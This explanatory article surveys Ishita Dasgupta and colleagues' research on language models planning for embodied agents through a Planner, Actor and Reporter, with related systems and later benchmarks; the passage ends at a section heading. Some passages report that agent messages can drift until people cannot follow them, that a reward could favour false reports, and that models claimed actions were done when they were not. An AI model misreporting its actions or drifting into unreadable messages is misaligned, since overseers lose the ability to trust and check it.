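# Ishita Dasgupta's work on language models as planners for embodied agents

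## What problem were these studies trying to solve?

Ishita Dasgupta is a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, with a background in physics and the computational study of human reasoning. In 2022 and 2023, she and her colleagues wrote two papers about embodied agents, which are programs that perceive and act through a body (in these papers, a simulated one). They wanted to give such agents some of what other models had already learned from the internet. In the Planner paper, *Collaborating with language models for embodied reasoning* by Dasgupta, Kaeser-Chen and colleagues (2023), a language model plans for the agent and receives reports in words of what the agent did and found. In the VLM paper, *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* by Sumers, Marino and colleagues (2023), a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and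 produces text, labels the agent's past behaviour, and the agent learns from the labels what words refer to.

A request in an appendix to the Planner paper illustrates the problem: fetch the coffee if it is still warm, and otherwise a soda. Someone has to go to the cup and check how warm it is before deciding what to bring. Going to the cup is an information-gathering action, which is one taken to learn a fact that the next decision needs. A language model can interpret the "if" and the "otherwise", but it can't touch the cup, and nothing in its training text bears on the temperature of this particular coffee. An agent with a body can reach the cup, but it may need a great deal of practice before it learns to check the temperature and choose accordingly.

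### Language models and prompts

Given some words, a language model computes how likely each possible next word is. It can write by picking likely words one after another. Researchers can also give the model a fixed list of phrases, score each phrase by multiplying the probabilities of its words, and take the one that scores highest. Planning systems have used both methods.

The models learn from text on the web, which includes many accounts of how people get things done. To draw on it, researchers write a prompt, the text that the model has to continue, and often include solved examples. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 one household task with its steps, followed by the name of a new task such as "make breakfast", and GPT-3 listed steps for the new task without any retraining. The prompt in the Planner paper contains five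 solved examples. Both groups call their approach "zero-shot" planning, although elsewhere the term often means no examples at all. Huang and colleagues use it to mean that the language model gets no further training, and in the Planner paper it means that the system gets no further practice in the environment.

A language model has never observed the results of anything it wrote, so it can make sensible suggestions that are useless to a robot. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes a kitchen robot whose user has spilled a drink. A language model may well suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no help if the kitchen doesn't have one or the robot can't use it.

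### Agents that learn by acting

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns by trial and error from a reward, a number that measures how well an attempt went. Ahn and colleagues gave a reward of 1 at the end of an attempt if the robot had carried out the command and 0 if it had not. An agent can also use many attempts to learn a value function, which estimates the total reward it can expect from its present situation. If the only reward is a final 1 or 0, and a late reward counts as much as an early one, the value function estimates the probability of success.

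A reward of this kind makes the coffee errand hard to learn. Bringing a soda earns 1 if the coffee has gone cold and 0 if it has not, and the agent cannot tell why from the reward alone. It has to discover the check by chance, remember the result, and connect both with a reward that arrives many movements later. Dasgupta and colleagues make the more general point that sophisticated RL agents can solve difficult tasks but need large amounts of training data and often struggle in unfamiliar environments and tasks. In another appendix, they report a baseline trained with RL alone and acknowledge that RL could learn the task.

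Behavioural cloning needs no reward, since the agent learns to copy recorded behaviour, usually that of people. Ahn and colleagues trained their robot's skills with both cloning and RL. At that stage of their data collection, the cloned skills succeeded more often, and they kept RL mainly for its value functions. But someone has to make the recordings for cloning, and if the agent is to follow instructions, someone also has to describe each recording in words.

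### Why words paired with behaviour are scarce

An agent that follows instructions needs grounding, which means linking words to the things, properties and actions they refer to in its world. Researchers usually study this as instruction following, where the agent must carry out an instruction given in ordinary language. The direct way to teach it is to collect many examples of behaviour, pair each with an instruction or a description, and let the agent learn the mapping between them.

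The web does not supply such pairs, and Sumers and colleagues give several reasons why they are hard to obtain. People typically have to write the words, which is expensive. The words also under-specify the behaviour. If an agent picks up a banana, both "lift a banana" and "lift something yellow" fit what it did, so a single label doesn't show which feature mattered. The format of an agent's recorded observations and movements also depends on how its builders designed it, so a team that changes the design may not be able to reuse the collection, whereas any language model can train on the same page of text. Agents that learned from these small collections could follow instructions within a narrow domain, but their grounding did not extend easily to new objects or concepts.

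The two DeepMind papers deal with different parts of this shortage. A model trained only on text can help an agent with a paraphrase or a new combination of familiar steps, but it cannot show the agent what the object named by an unfamiliar word looks like. A language model can put "lift the plane" in the right place in a plan, but the agent still can't follow the instruction if it never learned to tell a plane from a pear. The Planner paper therefore starts with an agent that already understands short instructions and uses a language model for the reasoning, while the VLM paper keeps the task as simple as lifting one object and focuses on the meaning of the words.

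### Two levels of control

Hierarchical RL is an old way of dividing a task between a high level that sets subgoals and a low level that makes the movements to reach them. Each high-level decision covers many movements, so fewer decisions come between a choice and its consequences. For the coffee errand, the high level would need perhaps two or three decisions: go to the cup, check it, and bring one thing or the other. The low level would handle the walking and grasping, and it could reuse those skills on other errands.

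Dasgupta and colleagues draw the parallel with their own system. The high level is the Planner, a language model that reads the task and issues instructions in words. The low level is the Actor, a trained agent that carries out short instructions in the environment. A high level trained by RL would normally receive observations from the environment, but a model that takes only text cannot. The system therefore needs a third component, the Reporter, to turn what happened into words.

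### What earlier planners fed back

Four systems from the first seven months of 2022 had already used a language model to plan an agent's actions. Both the systems and their models are now outdated, but the systems were the DeepMind researchers' starting point. They differed most in what information each language model received about the world while the agent carried out the plan.

The zero-shot planners that Huang and colleagues described in January 2022 received no feedback from the environment. The researchers tested 88 household tasks in VirtualHome, a simulated home, and asked people to judge whether the plans would do the job. The judges accepted GPT-3's plans 78% of the time, compared with 70% for plans that people had written using the simulator's restricted set of actions. But the simulator could execute only 8% of GPT-3's plans, because the wording rarely matched a permitted action.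 The researchers then replaced each step with the closest permitted action and added that action to the prompt before asking for the next step. This raised the share of executable plans to 73% but lowered the judges' approval to 66%. The only feedback was still the model's own last step in corrected wording, so a plan couldn't account for a fact discovered partway through, such as the temperature of a cup.

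SayCan, the system that Ahn and colleagues built for a real robot and described in April 2022, brought the environment in by a side door. The robot had a fixed set of skills, each with a short description such as "find a sponge". For every skill the system multiplied two numbers:

- the probability, from the language model, that the description is a sensible next step for the instruction;
- the probability, from a value function, that the robot would succeed at the skill from where it now stood.

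The robot carried out the skill with the highest product, then the system added that skill's description to the prompt and repeated the process. In a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of 101 instructions, compared with 67% without the value functions. The robot completed 74% of the instructions.

The language model received the name of the skill the robot had just attempted, but not how the attempt had gone. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that if a skill fails, the necessary feedback may not be available. When they added drawer-opening skills, all 21 plans were correct, but the robot executed only a third of them. The coffee errand would expose another gap, because the value function for picking up the cup estimates the chance of a successful grasp, which is the same whether the cup is warm or cold.

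In the same month, *Socratic Models* (Zeng, Attarian and colleagues, 2022) proposed combining several pretrained models by having them exchange text. Its robot demonstration used a simulated arm among blocks and bowls. An object detector listed what was on the table, the list went into the language model's prompt, and the model wrote steps for the arm to carry out. Such a list is a report about the world, but a narrow one that would include the coffee and the soda but not the temperature.

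*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, July 2022) focused on reports to the planner during a task. It pointed out that SayCan and the zero-shot planners, which were the work of the same first author, in effect assumed that every step succeeded. As the robot worked, the new system kept adding text to the prompt about whether the last skill had succeeded, which objects were in view, how much of the task was done, and what a person said in answer to a question. A simulated tabletop test with deliberate disturbances compared a planner that received only a list of objects with one that also received a running account of progress. With the progress account, success rose from 56% to 82% on sorting blocks into bowls of the same colour and from 4% to 26% on stacking all the blocks, but stayed at 30% on pushing them all to one corner or side. The reports in this test came from hand-written scripts,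 which are presumably more dependable than a robot's own perception.

Inner Monologue comes closest to the coffee errand because its language model could request missing information, but in those experiments a person supplied it. In the coffee errand, no one is there to say whether the coffee is warm. The Planner has to send the Actor to find out, then use the Reporter's report to choose the next instruction. Dasgupta and colleagues built their tasks around this kind of exchange.

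### The authors and the papers

Dasgupta took her doctorate in physics at Harvard in 2020, but she did the work in Sam Gershman's computational cognitive neuroscience laboratory. According to her web page, *Ishita Dasgupta*, she then held a postdoctoral post at Princeton with the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths before joining DeepMind in New York. Her dissertation, *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines* (2020), addresses why human judgements under uncertainty often agree with the rules of probability, which take a great deal of computation to apply exactly, but also go wrong in regular ways. Dasgupta's explanation is that people save effort by reusing earlier computations. This works well in familiar surroundings but produces errors when a question is unlike earlier ones.

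Her *Précis* of the thesis gives the example of people who are told that a room contains a table. They rate it more likely that the room also has "a chair, a curtain, a computer" or any other object beginning with C than that it has any object beginning with C, although both descriptions cover the same objects. She argues that the named examples influence which possibilities come to mind. Later chapters apply the same approach to machine learning. One examines a system for representing sentences, finds that it relied on shortcuts that happened to work on its training data, and shows that changing the data made its representations more systematic. The thesis emphasizes throughout the environment in which a mind or a program learns, and it predates her papers on language models as planners.

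Those papers are joint work, so their claims are not Dasgupta's alone. The Planner paper has seven authors, with Dasgupta first. They presented it at two workshops of NeurIPS 2022, a large annual machine-learning conference. It was a talk at the Language and Reinforcement Learning workshop (*LaReL*) on 2 December, where it won the best-paper award, and a poster at a workshop on foundation models for decision making. The paper has four pages of main text and ten of references and appendices, and they posted it on arXiv on 1 February 2023. The VLM paper appeared in July 2023 at ICML, another of the field's main conferences. Its first author is Theodore Sumers, a Princeton computer scientist who did the work as an intern at DeepMind, and its last is Dasgupta. Kenneth Marino, Arun Ahuja and Rob Fergus are co-authors of both papers.

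## Can a language model direct an agent when it cannot see or act?

Dasgupta and colleagues tested this in a simple grid world of 11 by 11 squares with walls round the edge. It contains the Actor and four objects, and all five start each episode in random places. Every object has a colour, a texture and a shape, so one might be called a "vertical striped pink inverse ex". Everyday knowledge, such as how kitchens work, doesn't help with these objects, so the Planner has to reason from the task and the reports.

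The Actor sees the grid as coloured pixels, up to five squares away in each direction. It can move, and it can pick up or examine an object it is standing on. Examining an object reveals hidden text. The researchers first trained the Actor with reinforcement learning to follow two kinds of instruction, "Pick up the X" and "Examine the X". The test objects were new combinations of colours, textures and shapes that it had seen separately.

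The Planner was Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022, in versions with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers did not train it further. Its prompt contained five solved episodes followed by the new task, and the model's output went straight to the Actor. The Reporter in these tests was a hard-coded rule that always gave accurate reports. Each instruction and report was added to the prompt, so the model wrote each new instruction as a continuation of the episode's transcript.

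### Deciding after one report

Each object has a "secret property", which is good, bad or unknown, and only examining the object reveals it. In the conditional task, an abstract version of the coffee errand, if one object (the decider) is good, the agent must pick up a second object, and otherwise a third.

In one of the solved examples, the decider is a teal h with a grid texture, and the two candidates are a purple tee and a dark red upside-down u. The Planner first tells the Actor to examine the teal h. The Actor walks to it and examines it, and the Reporter sends back the object's name and the value of its secret property, which is "good". The Planner then applies the rule and tells the Actor to pick up the purple tee. The Actor does so, and the Reporter confirms it.

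Only the second message requires reasoning. Given all the information, the 70B model named the right object 96% of the time and the 7B model 58%. The 7B model did little better than guessing between the two candidates, which would give 50%. The prompt may be part of the reason. In four of its five examples the decider turns out to be bad, so a model that copied the most common pattern would always choose the "otherwise" object and be right about half the time, if good and bad deciders were equally common. Dasgupta and colleagues do not break down the small model's errors, so this explanation is a guess.

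These percentages describe only the Planner's choice. An episode could still fail after a correct choice because the Actor sometimes did not carry out the instruction. The researchers attributed this to differences from the Actor's training, such as longer episodes or unfamiliar wording.

### Searching four objects

In the search task, the Actor has to pick up the only good object among four. If the Planner has the Actor examine objects one at a time until it finds the good one, the search is equally likely to take one, two, three or four examinations, or 2.5 on average. The Planner could lower the average to 2.25 by skipping the fourth examination, since the last object must be good if the other three are bad. None of the five solved examples shows this shortcut, because the good object comes first in three of them and third in the other two.

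The system did better here than on the conditional task, although the search takes more steps. The researchers hypothesize that because the examples vary in length, the Planner does not follow a fixed routine of one examination and one pickup, and can recover from a mistake by the Actor. That seems plausible, but the tasks also differ in other ways that could explain the result, and no experiment separates the explanations. Examining the wrong object during a search still gives the Actor information about a candidate, while in the conditional task it returns "unknown", which no example shows how to handle. The last step of a search is also easier, because the Planner only has to repeat the name in the latest report, while in the conditional task it must choose between two names that the report does not contain.

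One published transcript shows the Planner recovering after the Actor examines the wrong object. The objects are a red inverse ex, a teal circle, a dark blue tee and a pink inverse ex. The Planner asks the Actor to examine the red one, but the Actor examines the similar pink one and finds it bad. The Planner then has it examine the teal circle and the dark blue tee, which are also bad. By elimination, the red one must be good, but the Planner sends the Actor to examine the pink one, which was already reported to be bad. The Planner then returns to the red one, which is good, and has the Actor pick it up.

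The Planner did not assume the red object had been examined just because it had given the order, and this kept the episode from failing. But it used five examinations where three would have been enough. Its instructions follow the order of the list in the task, then return to the top. A model that just worked down the list would have produced exactly this transcript. Keeping track of which objects were still possible would have made the last two examinations unnecessary, though the task never explicitly states that one of the objects has to be good.

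### Irrelevant reports

In a further test on the search task, the Reporter also reported 20% of the Actor's irrelevant actions, with messages such as "I have moved up and right". Useless messages probably made up much more than 20% of all reports, since the Actor makes many moves on the way to each object. In the two transcripts that the researchers print, they make up 12 of the 17 reports sent before the final pickup.

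Success fell for both models, but more steeply for the 7B model than for the 70B model. The larger model used two strategies that its examples had not shown. Sometimes it repeated an instruction until the relevant report arrived. In one episode it gave the same order five times before receiving the report that the first object was bad. At other times it cycled through the four objects, issuing a new instruction after every message, so the reports no longer matched the latest instructions. In one case, an order to examine a yellow object was followed by a report that a pink one was good. The Planner correctly ordered the pink object to be picked up, using the object named in the report rather than the one in its own last instruction.

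When the researchers added the repeating strategy to the solved examples, the 70B model did as well as it had without the irrelevant reports. The 7B model improved but did not fully recover. Even with the larger model, each irrelevant report requires another run of an expensive language model. Dasgupta and colleagues note that a Reporter that leaves out irrelevant events would be more efficient.

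All the added messages were true, however, so this test does not address the harder problem of false reports. If the Reporter reported that a bad decider was good, the Planner could not detect the error from the text, and sound reasoning would lead it to choose the wrong object.

### The comparison with pure RL

The researchers also trained the Actor on the two tasks directly, with RL and no Planner. It began with the same skills in picking up and examining objects, and it received the reports as an extra input. After 140 million frames, it succeeded on about 25% of searches, the rate expected from picking up an object at random. On the conditional task it reached about 33%, which the researchers interpret as the Actor having learned to choose one of the three objects named in the task and ignore the fourth. Choosing at random between the two real candidates would have given 50%, so the Actor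 had apparently not learned that the decider is never the object to pick up.

The gap is large, but the two systems did not start with the same information. The Planner's prompt contains five worked examples of the winning strategy, which is to examine first and then choose. The RL agent had to discover that strategy by chance. Dasgupta and colleagues say that the baselines are not meant to show that RL cannot learn these tasks, and that better architectures and exploration strategies would no doubt improve the results. A fairer comparison would give the RL agent demonstrations too.

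The Planner still has a practical advantage. Five short texts take much less effort to produce than recorded behaviour or millions of frames of practice, and the language model could use the texts without further training.

### Can examples teach an agent to experiment?

If the strategy came from the examples, it matters how widely it applies. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which Dasgupta co-authored, took up this question. It concludes that a learner that only watches an expert can still learn a procedure for finding causes, and not just which things go together. The procedure is to intervene on each part of a system to see what it affects, then use the results to reach a goal. The learner can use it to find the causes in a new situation, provided that it can act there.

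They tested this with behavioural cloning in a small artificial system of five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed in every episode. The agent could intervene on each variable once and was then told which one to make as large as possible. D never influenced E, directly or indirectly, in the training recordings, but in the tests the strongest influence on E ran through D. The agent still achieved close to the best possible reward, and its choices matched the expert's better than they matched several simpler rules, such as repeating whichever intervention had given the highest value.

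That agent had a practically unlimited supply of demonstrations. In the same study, the 70B version of Chinchilla got only four, for a text game where objects differ in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, the player earns a reward for choosing the object that is unique in one of these dimensions, but isn't told which one. The player can first change an object's features and see whether choosing it earns a reward. Only two of the three dimensions mattered in the four examples, and Chinchilla was tested on an episode where the third mattered. It could solve that episode only when the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning.

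This makes the Planner's success look less like copying, since a model of the same size could apply an experimental strategy to a cause that its examples never involved. The test was favourable, though, because Lampinen and colleagues selected the examples for how well they worked on the two familiar dimensions. They also do not suggest that watching is as good as practice. In both studies, a demonstrator had already decided that an experiment was needed. Neither study tests whether a language model would think of examining the object if every example showed it being picked up without examination.

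### Current models as planners

Later models do far better at pure planning than Chinchilla did. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on 360 new problems, written in a formal language that states every object, every permitted action and the goal. GPT-3.5 solved none. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best specialised planning program solved 234. When the researchers replaced all meaningful names with random strings, Gemini still solved 231, so abstract objects are no longer much of an obstacle. But the models never had to gather information, because each problem stated everything they needed to know.

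A planner can also work without images if it gets the facts another way. *EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o in two simulated households, where it chose among ready-made skills and received text about failed actions. It completed 56% and 59% of the tasks with images, and 58% and 56% without them. On tasks that required detailed control of movement, removing the images cut performance by 40% to 70%. Even with images, the best model completed only 29% of the robot-arm tasks. These are old models, but the contrast supports the original division of labour, since text can be enough for choosing the next skill but is a poor basis for moving a gripper.

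Models have also become better at choosing what to find out, at least in simple cases. In *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments* (Sawyer, Ke and colleagues, 2024), models had to find which colour or shape earned a reward by trying objects one at a time, a task similar to the secret-property search. Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 were nearly as efficient as the optimal strategy when the reward depended on a single feature. Most models did worse when it depended on two features together.

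The models could choose a good next experiment but could not yet reliably build on a long series of them. A second game in the same study, about mixing potions, required them to carry what they learned from one round to the next. No model improved significantly over the rounds without help, but three of the four did when the researchers prompted them to summarise their observations after each round. When the rules then changed without warning, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 recovered with summaries and some background information, but their performance collapsed without them.

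When language models directed a real robot in 2025, they often failed to notice that they lacked information they needed. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) had models direct a wheeled robot on deliveries, using simple commands such as driving to a point on a map. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, while human operators completed 95%. No model ever completed the task in which the recipient had moved away from the marked place and the robot had to notice this and ask where the person was. In another task, Claude Opus 4.1 tried to get a better view of a bag before deciding whether it contained butter, but it turned too far, lost its bearings and gave up.

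By autumn 2026, scores were higher and the remaining faults were more specific. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, tested ten models on 157 planning tasks, and the best, GPT-6 Astra, completed 80%. Some of the failures resemble those in the 2022 transcripts. In a simulated science task, a DeepSeek model used three of its eight turns to inspect its surroundings again and never identified which object was the animal it needed. Gemini 4 Argon searched for a plant for 73 rounds without finding it. Two models ordered a simulated body to sit on a couch, then reported that it was seated and stopped, although it was still not sitting. Like the earliest planning systems, they treated a command as proof that the action had happened.

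A model may not use a relevant report even when it is in the prompt. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in software tasks. On one set of tasks, the agents came across the solution in about 80% of runs and opened or used it in 37% to 50%. On another, they saw it advertised more than 90% of the time but used it in fewer than 7% of attempts. These were not frontier models, and some may have avoided the files because using a ready-made answer looks like cheating. On the first set, a larger reasoning budget raised one model's use of the solution from 11% to 37%. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports that training small open models to explore before acting also improved their results in text-based household and science tasks.

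The closest current counterpart to the secret-property tasks is the simulated laboratory in *EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). An agent has to find a value, such as the concentration of an acid or the resistance of an unknown resistor, without being told how. It has to choose the measurements, operate the equipment with a robot arm and read the instruments through cameras. The best of seven agents, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded on 41% of the 35 tasks, and four of the others succeeded on fewer than 9%.

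Gao and colleagues then took over parts of the work to see what was holding the agents back. On five tasks they carried out every physical operation for the agent, which is like giving a Planner a flawless Actor. Three agents' success rates rose from at most 20% to at least 70%. Telling the agents which method to use, by contrast, did not improve any of them. This suggests that on these tasks the agents mostly knew what to do but could not carry it out. But about half of the strongest agents' failed runs went wrong after the agent had collected enough readings, because its result was inaccurate or it did not finish the experiment. When the task was to build the best possible device, agents tested at most one design in 80% of runs.

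A flawless Reporter would solve only part of the problem. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 391 hard robot tasks, which it had to carry out in full, including the movements. Working from the robot's sensors, it solved 28% in their controlled runs. When it could also ask for the exact state of every object, as it could with a flawless Reporter, it solved 45%. With unlimited chances to undo its mistakes and try again, but without that information, it solved 53%. With both, it solved 68%.

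## How do the planner and the agent come to understand each other?

The Reporter in the secret-property tasks was a hand-written rule that never made a mistake. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that most environments have no such rule, so they also tested whether a Reporter could learn what to tell the Planner from success and failure alone.

### Training the Reporter

The new task keeps the if/otherwise form but makes the condition visual. If the decider is close to the wall, the agent must pick up one object; otherwise, it must pick up another. Hidden text no longer gives the answer. The Actor has to walk over to the decider, and the Reporter has to judge the distance from the same coloured pixels the Actor receives. The Reporter then sends the Planner one of two fixed sentences, saying that the decider is close to the wall or far from it.

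The Reporter is a neural network built much like the Actor. When training starts, it hasn't learned how the images relate to the two sentences, so its reports are guesses. Its only feedback is the reward at the end of the episode, which depends on whether the Actor picked up the correct object. Dasgupta and colleagues found that RL on this reward was enough to raise the success rate and eventually teach the Reporter to send only truthful and relevant reports.

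Training converged after 500 frames, compared with about 100,000 for the Actor. It could still take a long time, because each episode might require several queries to a slow language model. The researchers call the result a proof of concept. The experiment uses the same small grid world, and they plot the rise in success without stating a final rate. The Reporter learned only when to use each of two sentences that people had written for it. Both are about the decider and the wall, so it had no way to send an irrelevant sentence, and the result is weak evidence for the claim about relevance. For later versions, the researchers suggest starting with a pretrained model that can already describe images, then using RL to teach it what the Planner needs to know.

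### Why the reward favoured the truth

The reward depends on picking up the right object, not on whether the report is true. Truthful reports lead to more reward only because of how the Planner interprets them. The researchers did not train the Planner on this task, and it had already learned from ordinary text what "close to the wall" means.

Suppose that the decider is close to the wall in half of all episodes, that the Actor never fails, and that the Planner follows a report correctly with probability p. A true report then leads to success with probability p, and a false one with probability 1 − p, because the Planner reaches the right object only by misapplying the report. A Reporter that always sends the same sentence is right half the time, so its success rate is the average of p and 1 − p, which is 0.5 whatever the value of p.

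The values of p in the table come from the earlier conditional task, where the 70B model chose correctly 96% of the time and the 7B model 58%. The table is an illustration, not a result of the Reporter experiment.

| Reports | Chance of success | p = 0.96 | p = 0.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always true | p | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Always the same sentence | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always false | 1 − p | 0.04 | 0.42 |

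With the stronger Planner, the reward almost perfectly distinguishes true reports from false ones. With the weaker one, a Reporter that always tells the truth scores only 8 percentage points higher than one that always sends the same sentence. Because chance affects each episode, the number of episodes needed to detect a difference grows roughly with the inverse square of its size. A Reporter paired with the weaker Planner would therefore need at least 30 times as many episodes to get an equally clear signal.

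If p fell below 0.5, perhaps because the Planner tended to confuse the two branches of the rule, false reports would earn more reward than true ones. The reward also favors true reports only when their accuracy affects the Planner's choice. If the Reporter could write its own sentences, it could say that an object was touching the wall when the object was one square away. The Planner would still choose the right object, and the reward would be the same.

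### When both sides learn

If RL also trained the Planner, the reward would no longer depend on the Reporter's sentences having their ordinary meaning. A Reporter that sent "close" for every distant object, paired with a Planner that had learned to read "close" as "distant", would earn the same reward as a truthful Reporter with an ordinary Planner.

When agents start with human language and then train together on a task, their words may lose their usual meanings and people may no longer be able to follow the messages, even as the agents' success keeps rising. Researchers call this "language drift". Two common remedies are to hold one agent fixed and to keep training on human language alongside the task reward.

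### Learning to give instructions

*Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals*, a follow-up study by Ahuja, Kopparapu and colleagues (2023), used both remedies. Dasgupta is the last of its four authors. The high-level agent that gave instructions learned while the low-level agent that followed them stayed fixed, whereas in the Reporter experiment the reporting component learned while the Planner stayed fixed.

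The low-level agent learned its language from pairs of people playing in a simulated 3D world. One person, the Setter, could watch but not act, and typed instructions into a chat. The other, the Solver, controlled the body and carried out the instructions. The researchers trained the agent by behavioural cloning on the Solvers' movements, so it learned to turn an instruction and a stream of images into actions. They then froze it so that later training could not change it.

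The high-level agent learned from the Setters' side of the same recordings. It received images and produced an instruction once every eight time steps, which the low-level agent followed until the next one came. The high-level agent's training minimised a weighted sum of two losses:

- total loss = w₁ × cloning loss + w₂ × RL loss
- cloning loss = −ln π(g | o)
- RL loss = −(R − V) × ln π(g | o)

Here π(g | o) is the probability that the high-level agent assigns to instruction g after seeing images o. Training averages each loss over many examples. In the cloning loss, g is what a human Setter typed, so the loss falls as the agent becomes more likely to give the same instruction. In the RL loss, g is an instruction the agent issued, R is the total reward that followed, and V is the value function's estimate of that reward. Training makes the instruction more likely if R is higher than V and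 less likely if it is lower.

All four test tasks required the agent to reach a golden apple behind a gate. To open the gate, it had to place a key, an object of the right colour, on a sensor. The two easy tasks had only one key, directly in front of the starting position. The two hard tasks had several possible keys, and the agent couldn't see the sensor's colour from where it started. In each pair, one task had an apple behind only one of the two gates, while the other had apples behind both gates but a key for only one of them. The sensors were on a different level from the keys, so the agent couldn't try every object. In the hard tasks, it had to find out which colours the sensors required before choosing a key.

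The researchers compared this system with a flat agent, which had the same architecture but chose a movement at every step. The flat agent also trained with both cloning and RL, with the added task of predicting the Setter's instructions. It learned the easy tasks but not the hard ones, while the two-level system learned all four. Both had the same data, so the advantage apparently came from acting through instructions, and not just from having seen them.

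With only the cloning loss or only the RL loss, the two-level system learned none of the tasks in the training time allowed. When the researchers weighted one loss 1,000 times as heavily as the other, the system did reasonably well on the easy tasks but failed the hard ones. Cloning alone probably failed because the Setters had been instructing capable people, so copying them gave no practice in dealing with the low-level agent's mistakes. RL alone had to find useful instructions among a vast number of possible sentences.

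The successful agent's instructions fit this explanation. "Drop it" was more common in the hard tasks, where the low-level agent could pick up the wrong object. "Move back" and "Move forward" were also more common there and may have helped it look around. Ahuja and colleagues are cautious about both interpretations. The words came from the human recordings, but the reward could teach the agent when they were useful.

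Because the low-level agent was frozen, the two agents could not invent a private code, and a person could read the instructions. Freezing fixed the low-level agent's response to each sentence, but that response might not match what a person would understand. If an odd phrase happened to make the low-level agent turn in a useful direction, RL could reward the planner for using it. The cloning loss discouraged this by favouring instructions that people had used in similar situations.

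Unlike the Planner, this high-level agent takes pixels as input, so it needs no Reporter. But it is not a pretrained language model, so it had to learn which instructions to give from recordings of people. Ahuja and colleagues suggest using a pretrained model to supply likely instructions in future. Vision-language models made it possible to combine visual input with pretraining on a large amount of text.

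### Choosing movements from a picture

Even a model that can see may find it hard to put a precise movement into words. Nasiriany, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *PIVOT*, a paper that Dasgupta co-authored, got round this by drawing the options on the image. Their method works in rounds:

1. The program picks about ten possible movements at random and draws them on the camera image as numbered arrows.
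2. A vision-language model, usually GPT-4V, reasons about the task and names the best few numbers.
3. The program draws a new set of arrows clustered around those choices, and the process repeats.

After the last round, the robot carries out the chosen movement. The arrows give the model and the robot a shared way to refer to positions in space, and the model needs no robot training. When the researchers compared the model's choices with recorded human movements, choosing among arrows worked much better than choosing among words such as "left" and "up".

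A real robot asked to pick up a Coke can reached it half the time after a single round, but never grasped it successfully. With three rounds and three parallel runs of the process, it reached the can every time and grasped it 67% of the time. Repeated rounds helped less clearly in navigation. Averaged over four tasks, success rose from about 38% to 81% with parallel runs alone, and to 75% with parallel runs and repeated rounds together. The tests were too small for the difference between 81% and 75% to mean much.

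The models of the time had limitations that the arrows could not fix. None could reliably choose movements by depth, and objects often disappeared from view as the camera approached them. Asked to move an apple to a banana, a model might go straight to the banana without fetching the apple. It could also reason sensibly and then name the wrong arrow. Larger versions of Gemini did better than smaller ones, so Nasiriany and colleagues expected some of these problems to lessen, but they also suggested training on data from robots.

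### One model that sees, reasons and acts

Another option is to train a single model to connect its knowledge directly to action. In an early example from Apple, *Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies for Embodied Tasks*, Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues (2024) kept a language model frozen and used RL to train small networks on either side of it. One converted images into a form the language model could process, and the other converted its output into actions. The image network does a job like the Reporter's, but it passes on lists of numbers that people can't read.

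The system worked in simulated homes, and some of its test instructions closely resembled the coffee errand, such as putting an apple in the fridge if the fridge was open and on the table otherwise. The system succeeded on 42% of 1,000 new tasks, compared with 25% for an agent without a pretrained language model and 22% for language models used without further training.

Google DeepMind took the idea further in December 2025 with *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), which describes an agent that plays 3D video games by looking at the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. The agent is built around Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Google's vision-language model. The same model writes its reasoning, talks to the user and produces the key presses and mouse movements, which it also writes as text that a program can convert into commands.

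Most of the training data came from people playing games, including pairs of Setters and Solvers like those in the language-subgoals study. These recordings contain no reasoning, so the team had a larger Gemini model add reasoning and dialogue to a small set of good examples. After training the agent to imitate the recordings and these examples, the team trained it further with RL on tasks whose results a program could check.

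SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, which could follow only short instructions. In the games it had trained on, it came close to human players under the same time limits, though it was weaker at combat and gathering resources. Some limits were as short as three seconds, and people did better without them. In two unfamiliar games, SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 percentage points. It could also improve by practising on tasks that Gemini set and scored.

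SIMA 2 could also gather information. In one demonstration, a user asked what some egg-shaped objects were made of. SIMA 2 walked over to one, read the on-screen text and answered that they seemed to be plants containing carbon. Dasgupta and colleagues had divided the same kind of task among a Planner, an Actor and a Reporter.

The strongest evidence that models need training on action, as well as knowledge of what to do, is how badly the original Gemini models played. Without training on the game data, Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of tasks and the larger Gemini Pro 7.0%, even after considerable work on their prompts.

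However, the training lowered Flash-Lite's scores by 8% on a coding test, 15% on a mathematics test and almost 20% on a science test. The SIMA Team considers these losses modest, but they affect the reasoning abilities that make a pretrained model useful for planning.

A single model avoids some of the information loss that comes from passing messages in words. Ahuja and colleagues point out that a sentence leaves out much of what an agent sees and does. A Reporter has to select what to report before the Planner can reason about it, whereas a model that receives the images can return to a detail that seemed unimportant earlier. But it can do so only while the images remain in its memory, and SIMA 2 has a short memory because it has to respond quickly.

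### Why a separate planner came back

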